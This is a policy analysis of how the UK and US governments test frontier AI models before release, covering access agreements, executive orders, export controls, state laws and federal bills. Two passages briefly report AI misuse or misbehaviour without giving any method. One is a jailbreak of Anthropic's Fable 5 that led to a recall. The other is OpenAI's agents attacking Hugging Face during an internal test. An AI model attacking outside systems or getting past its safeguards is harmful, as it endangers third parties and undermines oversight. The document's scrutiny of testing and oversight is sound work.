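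A government could avoid some of these problems with a binding contract, in which a developer might promise access 30 days before every launch and agree to pay a penalty if it gives access late. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to sign. CNA reported that the companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Meta and Amazon, which had taken part in the Bletchley summit, were not on the list.

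A developer that hands over a model a few days before launch leaves AISI time only for its automated tests, in which AISI says it has low confidence. The developer can still truthfully say that a government tested the model before release. Counts such as "more than 40" and "more than 30" can therefore mislead, because they do not distinguish a quick automated check from a month's work.

The parties also decide whether to publish the results. CAISI's announcement does not name the models it tested in its 40 evaluations. There may be good reasons to withhold results, especially when an evaluation reveals a way to make a weapon. But the public then cannot tell whether a company released a model despite a bad report, which these agreements allow.

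### Models that government testers missed

In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by a Politico story that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of the Bletchley agreement. The Bletchley statement was not binding, so naming the company was about the strongest sanction the government had.

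The best-documented case is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards, for a group of approved partners. Anthropic did not give AISI the model beforehand, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which restates the restriction without giving a reason for it. AISI had tested the first Mythos, which was not open to the public either.

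A likelier reason emerged later in the month, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the administration wanted time to secure US systems first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or the US government had already tested Astra. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that Washington's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic's quoted explanation does not mention the request.

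On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", in the words of WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). One of them was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

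The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic first showed Mythos in April and proposed access for ENISA in late May. Months of argument followed over how much ENISA could see, during which the White House restricted foreign access to the model. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but by then Anthropic had launched version 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Anthropic declined to comment. Testing a model after a newer version has launched can still help a government protect its networks from the model, but it can no longer influence the developer's decision to release it.

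### The case for agreements, and against relying on them

Agreements let governments start testing quickly. AISI tested its first unreleased model within months of the institute's launch, when no legislator could have defined a good test with much confidence. Agreements are also easy to revise, whereas a list of required tests in a statute would soon be out of date. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

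Agreements may also secure deeper access than a law would. A company under legal compulsion has a reason to hand over only what the law requires and dispute other requests, while a company that expects to benefit may offer more, such as a model without safeguards or help from its staff. Developers benefit because government testers report flaws privately while there is still time to fix them. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent, and did not list legal powers among the reasons.

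Testing by agreement depends on developers' goodwill, and an obvious objection is that goodwill is least reliable when a test might delay a valuable product, which is when it matters most. Agreements also leave testers exposed to politics. As far as anyone has reported, AISI and Anthropic had not fallen out before September 2026, but AISI still lost access.

However, a British statute might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering this one there. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The episode therefore supports the case for a firm understanding between the British and American governments, or for an American law, more than the case for a British one.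 Companies do want to sell most models in Britain, and a British law would help more with those.

Some Americans also want compulsory reviews. In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration to make government contracts conditional on passing a security review. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and a permanent office in the Commerce Department would enforce them. The rules would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A company could still avoid the review by giving up federal business.

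A government could combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements by setting a legal minimum for access and letting its institute negotiate for more. Companies may be less forthcoming with an institute that also punishes them, so it seems sensible to give the legal powers to another body.

### Britain's missing bill

The British government once intended to legislate. In March 2025 an MP asked whether the institute might get regulatory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to bring forward legislation on the most powerful AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But when asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026 Narayan declined to "speculate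 on legislation" ahead of future sessions of Parliament.

Under regulation at the point of use, the medical regulator handles AI in hospitals, for example, and the financial regulator handles AI in banks. This approach is reasonable for most products, but it does little about a model that is dangerous before any hospital or bank has bought it. Pre-deployment testing is meant for such models.

Pressure grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government's AI update three days later listed no frontier AI bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a private member's bill to ban the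 development of superintelligent AI but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had taken evidence from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Narayan, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

Narayan went a little further on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this included no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. Even the reporting duty might apply only to victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

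Members of the Lords have tried to use the same bill to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI, and one from Lord Birt that would create a single regulator for cyber resilience. The government opposed the single regulator. A cyber security bill is an awkward place for a law on testing frontier models, because many of the risks, such as help with biological weapons, have nothing to do with computer networks.

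On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal so far, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would use technical evidence from AISI to decide which risks are acceptable. Committee reports do not bind the government, but it normally has two months to reply, which makes a response due in January 2027.

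## On what authority has the United States executive reviewed models?

No federal statute expressly lets the president or an agency test an AI model before its release. Two presidents have therefore relied on requests and on laws Congress wrote for other purposes. Joe Biden issued an order that used a Korean War statute to make developers report the results of their own tests. Donald Trump revoked that order and in June 2026 signed one that set up a voluntary review. Ten days later, his Commerce Department made a developer cut off access to two models, probably by using export controls.

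### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required some companies to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The requirement covered companies developing models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not require outsiders to run the tests. It also did not let the government delay a release, so a developer could launch a model even after reporting an alarming result.

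Biden's legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to collect information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Act is best known for letting the president make companies put government defence contracts ahead of other work. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey manufacturers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

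Critics, many of them Republicans and business groups, objected that Congress had passed the Act so that the armed forces could get what they needed, and that Biden was using it to police the safety of commercial software. They argued that the government was not buying anything from these developers, that there was no shortage to manage, and that a duty to keep reporting indefinitely looked more like regulation than a survey. Defenders replied that section 705 is broadly worded and that powerful AI models are clearly relevant to defence.

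The defenders probably had the better argument on reporting. It would be much harder to argue that a power to collect information lets the government make a developer hand over a model. Section 705 mentions inspecting a company's property, and a government lawyer might stretch that to include a model, but no administration is known to have tried. Most of the Act is also temporary, so a testing programme based on it would depend on Congress renewing the Act.

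The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on the dispute.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration returned to government review of models after Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of a new order would have made review mandatory. A draft in May would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump put off signing, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The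 order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes this as a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation factions of his administration.

Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps.

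The agencies develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners," who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to these models or other cyber tools.

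This differs from the 2023 order in several ways. Biden's threshold was a number that a developer could calculate before training began. Trump's depends on what the model can do, which is closer to the real concern, but a developer cannot check its model against a secret benchmark. The new order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside it. (CAISI's separate agreements with developers are not limited in this way.)

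Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run before release "to other trusted partners", not before public release, as press reports often said. The order sets no criteria for choosing the trusted partners and no limit on how long they may then have the model to themselves. It also doesn't specify what the government should do with the model during the 30 days. The review is probably meant to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses in important networks before attackers can use the model against them, as much as to test whether the model is safe to release.

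Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because the order invokes no specific statute and courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without one. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

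### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of those other powers within two weeks. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. A company that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, then found a way to jailbreak Fable. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

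People in the administration told Cai and Haslett (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, 2026) that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to the company's account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic had to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

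The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these and that the risk was no greater than with other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge. An independent evaluator could have tried the jailbreak on Fable and GPT-5.5 and compared the results, but no one has published such a comparison.

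The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the letter. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that people linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this during their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. A control on foreign users makes more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as well.

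Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted nineteen days, so access returned around 1 July. She objects that customers had no warning and that the government had not published its criteria for switching off a model or a way for a developer to get it reinstated.

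### The export-control theory

The government has not published the legal basis for the letter. Rozenshtein thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

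Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to an Indian engineer in a California office is legally an export to India. This would explain how a letter about exports could apply to Anthropic's staff. The rule does not treat lawful permanent residents as foreign, so if the letter covered every foreign national, it went further than the rule.

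The bureau normally imposes new controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Formally, the company can still apply for a licence, but it cannot make those exports until it gets one. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

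How well this works for an AI model depends on what the government thinks is being exported.

Model weights fit the regulations best, because whoever receives them has the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule. Anthropic's customers send text to the company's servers and get text back, without ever receiving the weights of Fable or Mythos. A control on weights would therefore affect few people other than foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

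The government could instead argue that the model's answers are exports. If Fable explained to someone abroad how to build a tool for breaking into networks, the explanation might well count as technology under the regulations. This argument is reasonable for dangerous answers, but most of what people ask a model for is harmless. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides could not agree on.

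The broadest argument is that a foreigner's use of the model over the internet is itself an export. This is doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software running on somebody else's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. There would have been little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such access, although legislators sometimes pass bills merely to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber cannot settle what the law already means. Still, if the letter was as broad as Anthropic says, it probably went beyond what the regulations clearly support. No court appears to have decided the question.

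Even if the theory is right, it gives the government no power to evaluate anything. Export law controls who may receive a technology. A government can use it to pressure a developer that refuses a test, but the law does not require the developer to provide a model, remove its safeguards or answer a tester's questions. The letter shut the models down worldwide only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

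### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter and while Fable and Mythos were still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model openly, but instead gave a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were, which it said the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said he was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes all three statements.

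Officials had not yet finished the framework that the June order required, so there was no agreed procedure. De Mooy writes that the episode left unclear when the government's allotted time starts, on what grounds it may be extended, and what happens when it runs out. By her count, about 100 organisations were on the approved-access list by early August, and nobody had published how they were chosen.

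OpenAI may have been afraid of getting the same treatment as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is certain that the company had noticed that treatment, and the timing makes this plausible. But nobody has produced evidence that the government threatened OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to cooperate. On the day of the June order, it published its own proposals on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI may still have disliked waiting for review that particular week, even if it supported government review in general.

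### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the framework by the order's deadline at the beginning of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

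Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites several people briefed on those meetings, is the main public source on the framework's contents. By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

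The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly avoids restricting them after release. This is hard to reconcile with a concern for security. A check before release matters most for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall weights that others have already copied. One argument for the exclusion is that the best open models have been several months behind the closed ones, which may have given defenders time to prepare.

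Even the companies may not have the final text of the framework. They sent back edits on a draft, but in September Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they were essentially relying on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. It did not appear to have been published by early December.

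Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the benchmark could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But De Mooy points out that encryption export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish the types of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review, and yearly figures on how many models they reviewed and with what outcome, without helping attackers much.

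The government has also disclosed less about the testing it already did. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order was put into effect. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI was still not publishing research and had no permanent leader. Officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

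### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

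The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to hire an external auditor to check the controls, and to set up an independent board committee to review the audit reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that there is no formal way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

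Such an auditor could report that the monitoring runs as designed without having tested the model. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat.

The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of their 3 December meeting with members of the administration's AI task force. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January too. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will keep their promises.

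The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, may propose something firmer. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it is reportedly chartered to consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

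The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The agency has the legal power to do this, but such evidence mainly establishes what a company did and told its customers, so it is a poor substitute for testing a model before anyone uses it.

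### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now runs what amounts to a licensing system. It says the president decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, although Congress has not given him that power. The administration says that participation is voluntary and that its own concern is security.

The word "voluntary" is accurate for the text of the June order, which sets no penalty for ignoring the framework, but less accurate for what happened to Anthropic. Officials asked it to withdraw a model "voluntarily", and when it did not, they imposed a control that took two models offline. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) contrasts this with the order's promise ten days earlier not to force compliance. The letter did not technically breach the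 order, because clause 3(c) covers only section 3. But a developer reading that clause in early June would reasonably have expected to be able to decline a request without losing its product.

The Fable episode, however, looks more like a product recall than licensing. Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it launches. Anthropic launched Fable without permission, and the government intervened afterwards because of a report about a specific flaw. Governments recall dangerous cars without concluding that each new model needs a licence, although car recalls are governed by a statute with standards and a procedure.

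The GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence for the licensing claim. OpenAI showed officials the model before launch, limited access at their request, and released it broadly after they approved. In September, a senior official said the government's policy was to test every new frontier model before AISI did, which suggests that such requests had become routine.

The administration's claim to be concerned with security also holds up only in part. Giving banks and hospitals a head start is sensible, and 30 days is a modest period for it. Two weeks after the June letter, officials also held back OpenAI, which they would have had little reason to do if the letter had been only revenge on Anthropic, a company the Pentagon disliked. But if security were the only concern, one would expect similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, some attention to open models, and a public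 explanation of what had changed by the time Fable came back.

Secrecy makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that if the government has a role in choosing trusted partners, that role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Just Security focuses more on companies on good terms with the administration. It argues that the leading developers and the White House could together decide who gets the best models, and that smaller firms would struggle to catch up.

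"Informal licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated GPT-5.6. Whether it describes the whole system depends on what would happen if a developer declined a review and released a strong model in which no one had reported a flaw. No developer is publicly known to have done this yet. An informal system could be worse for developers than a formal one, because an ordinary licensing statute would probably give them published standards, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Whether they have any comparable rights now is a separate legal question. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, provided that outsiders had assessed it and there were protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

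## What do American state laws require, and what would Congress add?

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, while Congress has passed none. California and New York make large developers disclose what outside testing they arrange, and Illinois will add an annual independent audit from 2028. No state yet requires developers to give outsiders a model to test before release. Two bills in Congress would require this, and another would stop states from making such rules.

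### Disclosure, audit and testing

A company can satisfy a duty to disclose and a duty to be audited without any outsider ever using its model. Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework that promises internal tests of whether each model could help someone make a biological weapon. When it releases a model, it truthfully discloses that no third party took part in the tests, and an auditor confirms from the records that they took place. The company has kept its promises, but everyone still depends on its own measurement of what the model can do, and only a duty to have outsiders test the model would change that.

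### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they "approach" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. With each new model, they must also report what role third-party evaluators played.

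A developer could apparently comply with the law by stating that it uses no third parties. But it must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise of outside testing becomes enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which also gives cautious companies a reason to promise little. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

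*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. For outside testing, at least, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, and the report says California still needs a stronger "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

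Two other Californian bills from 2025 concerned those who would verify AI models. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to hire a certifier or auditor, so both would have worked best alongside a requirement that developers be audited.

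New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and similar disclosures about third parties. But developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include that ban.

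Illinois' SB 315 will be the first of the three to require outside involvement, through annual audits starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised, which a reader of the company's own report cannot. But the audits check compliance, so a company that promised only weak tests can comply by running them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair defence of what the states have done so far but a weaker reason to require nothing more, because a legislature can require an independent test without writing the test's details into the statute.

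### The federal bills

Four bills show how differently Congress might approach the subject. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | What triggers it | Who evaluates | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | No release without taking part; at least $1 million a day for violations |
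| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Training compute above 10^26, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | Private auditors and federally licensed verifiers | Yearly audits; verifiers report at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders to suspend a model |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | Over $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue from the system | No one | Incident reports within 15 days | Orders to slow or shut down a system; up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
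| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | NSA | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote the first of these. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which already has people who can do classified tests because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Developers would have to give the department a model's weights, code and training data on request. A company would have to take part before it could release its model, but it apparently could release the model even if the results were alarming. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime the department would send Congress a plan for a permanent system.

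The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require each "large" developer to hire a private auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A developer is "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

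A "very large" developer, with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also need a federally licensed independent verification organisation. This verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are good enough and whether the developer follows them. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier would have seven more days to say whether the planned fixes are adequate.

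This bill comes closer to requiring outside testing. Verifiers could examine a company's systems, and to get a licence they would have to tell the government which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. They would therefore probably test models, but the bill does not require them to test each model before release.

The standard verifiers would apply is also hard to use. Under it, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but no evaluation can measure whether they do. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

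The bill's timing, compute threshold and liability rules also have weaknesses. The duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client, but the bill sets no date for that licence. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. This immunity may persuade firms to enter a new and risky market, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

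Under the Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and could order them to use it. The bill does not require evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. To be covered, a system must also have earned $500 million the previous year, which excludes newly released systems unless regulators count them as new versions of older ones.

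### How the NSA review would work

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the four that combines a mandatory government test, a fixed testing period and conditions on release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, describes its main steps. Suppose the bill has become law, the Commerce Department has written its rules, and a developer finishes a model in February.

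On 1 March, the developer gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The agency then looks for capabilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The first 30 days end on 31 March. If the NSA needs longer, it can have one extension, to 30 April.

Suppose the NSA finishes on 20 April, finds that the model can break into software that hospitals use, and recommends a stronger filter. The developer generally has to add the filter before it releases the model. If that takes until June, the model comes out in June, because the 60-day limit applies only to the NSA.

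If 30 April passes and the NSA hasn't completed the required review, the developer may release the model anyway. The sponsors presumably included this rule so that an agency could not block a model indefinitely by doing nothing. But a dangerous model could also reach the public because the NSA was short of testers. The British institute's most intensive evaluations take several weeks, so 30 days is enough for one thorough test by a team that is ready to start, but it might not be enough if three companies submitted models in the same week.

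The number of submissions would depend heavily on the Commerce Department's rules. A developer would have to return to the NSA before releasing a substantial modification, and companies update their models often. If most updates counted as substantial, the NSA would spend much of its time on minor changes, and companies would have a reason to put off fixing faults. If few updates counted, a developer could get approval for a modest model and then improve it considerably without another review.

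Gottheimer told an audience in Washington that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about the clearances, but the government does not obviously have more capacity, as the American AI institute has a budget of only $10 million a year. The NSA has far more money and some of the world's best hackers, which may be why the bill gives it the job, but as a signals intelligence agency it is a less natural choice for work on biological weapons.

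The bill would make the voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June order compulsory and extend it beyond cyber capabilities. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

### Preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject, even where no conflict exists. Lawyers call both preemption. A federal law that sets a floor lets states add stricter rules, while one that sets a ceiling does not.

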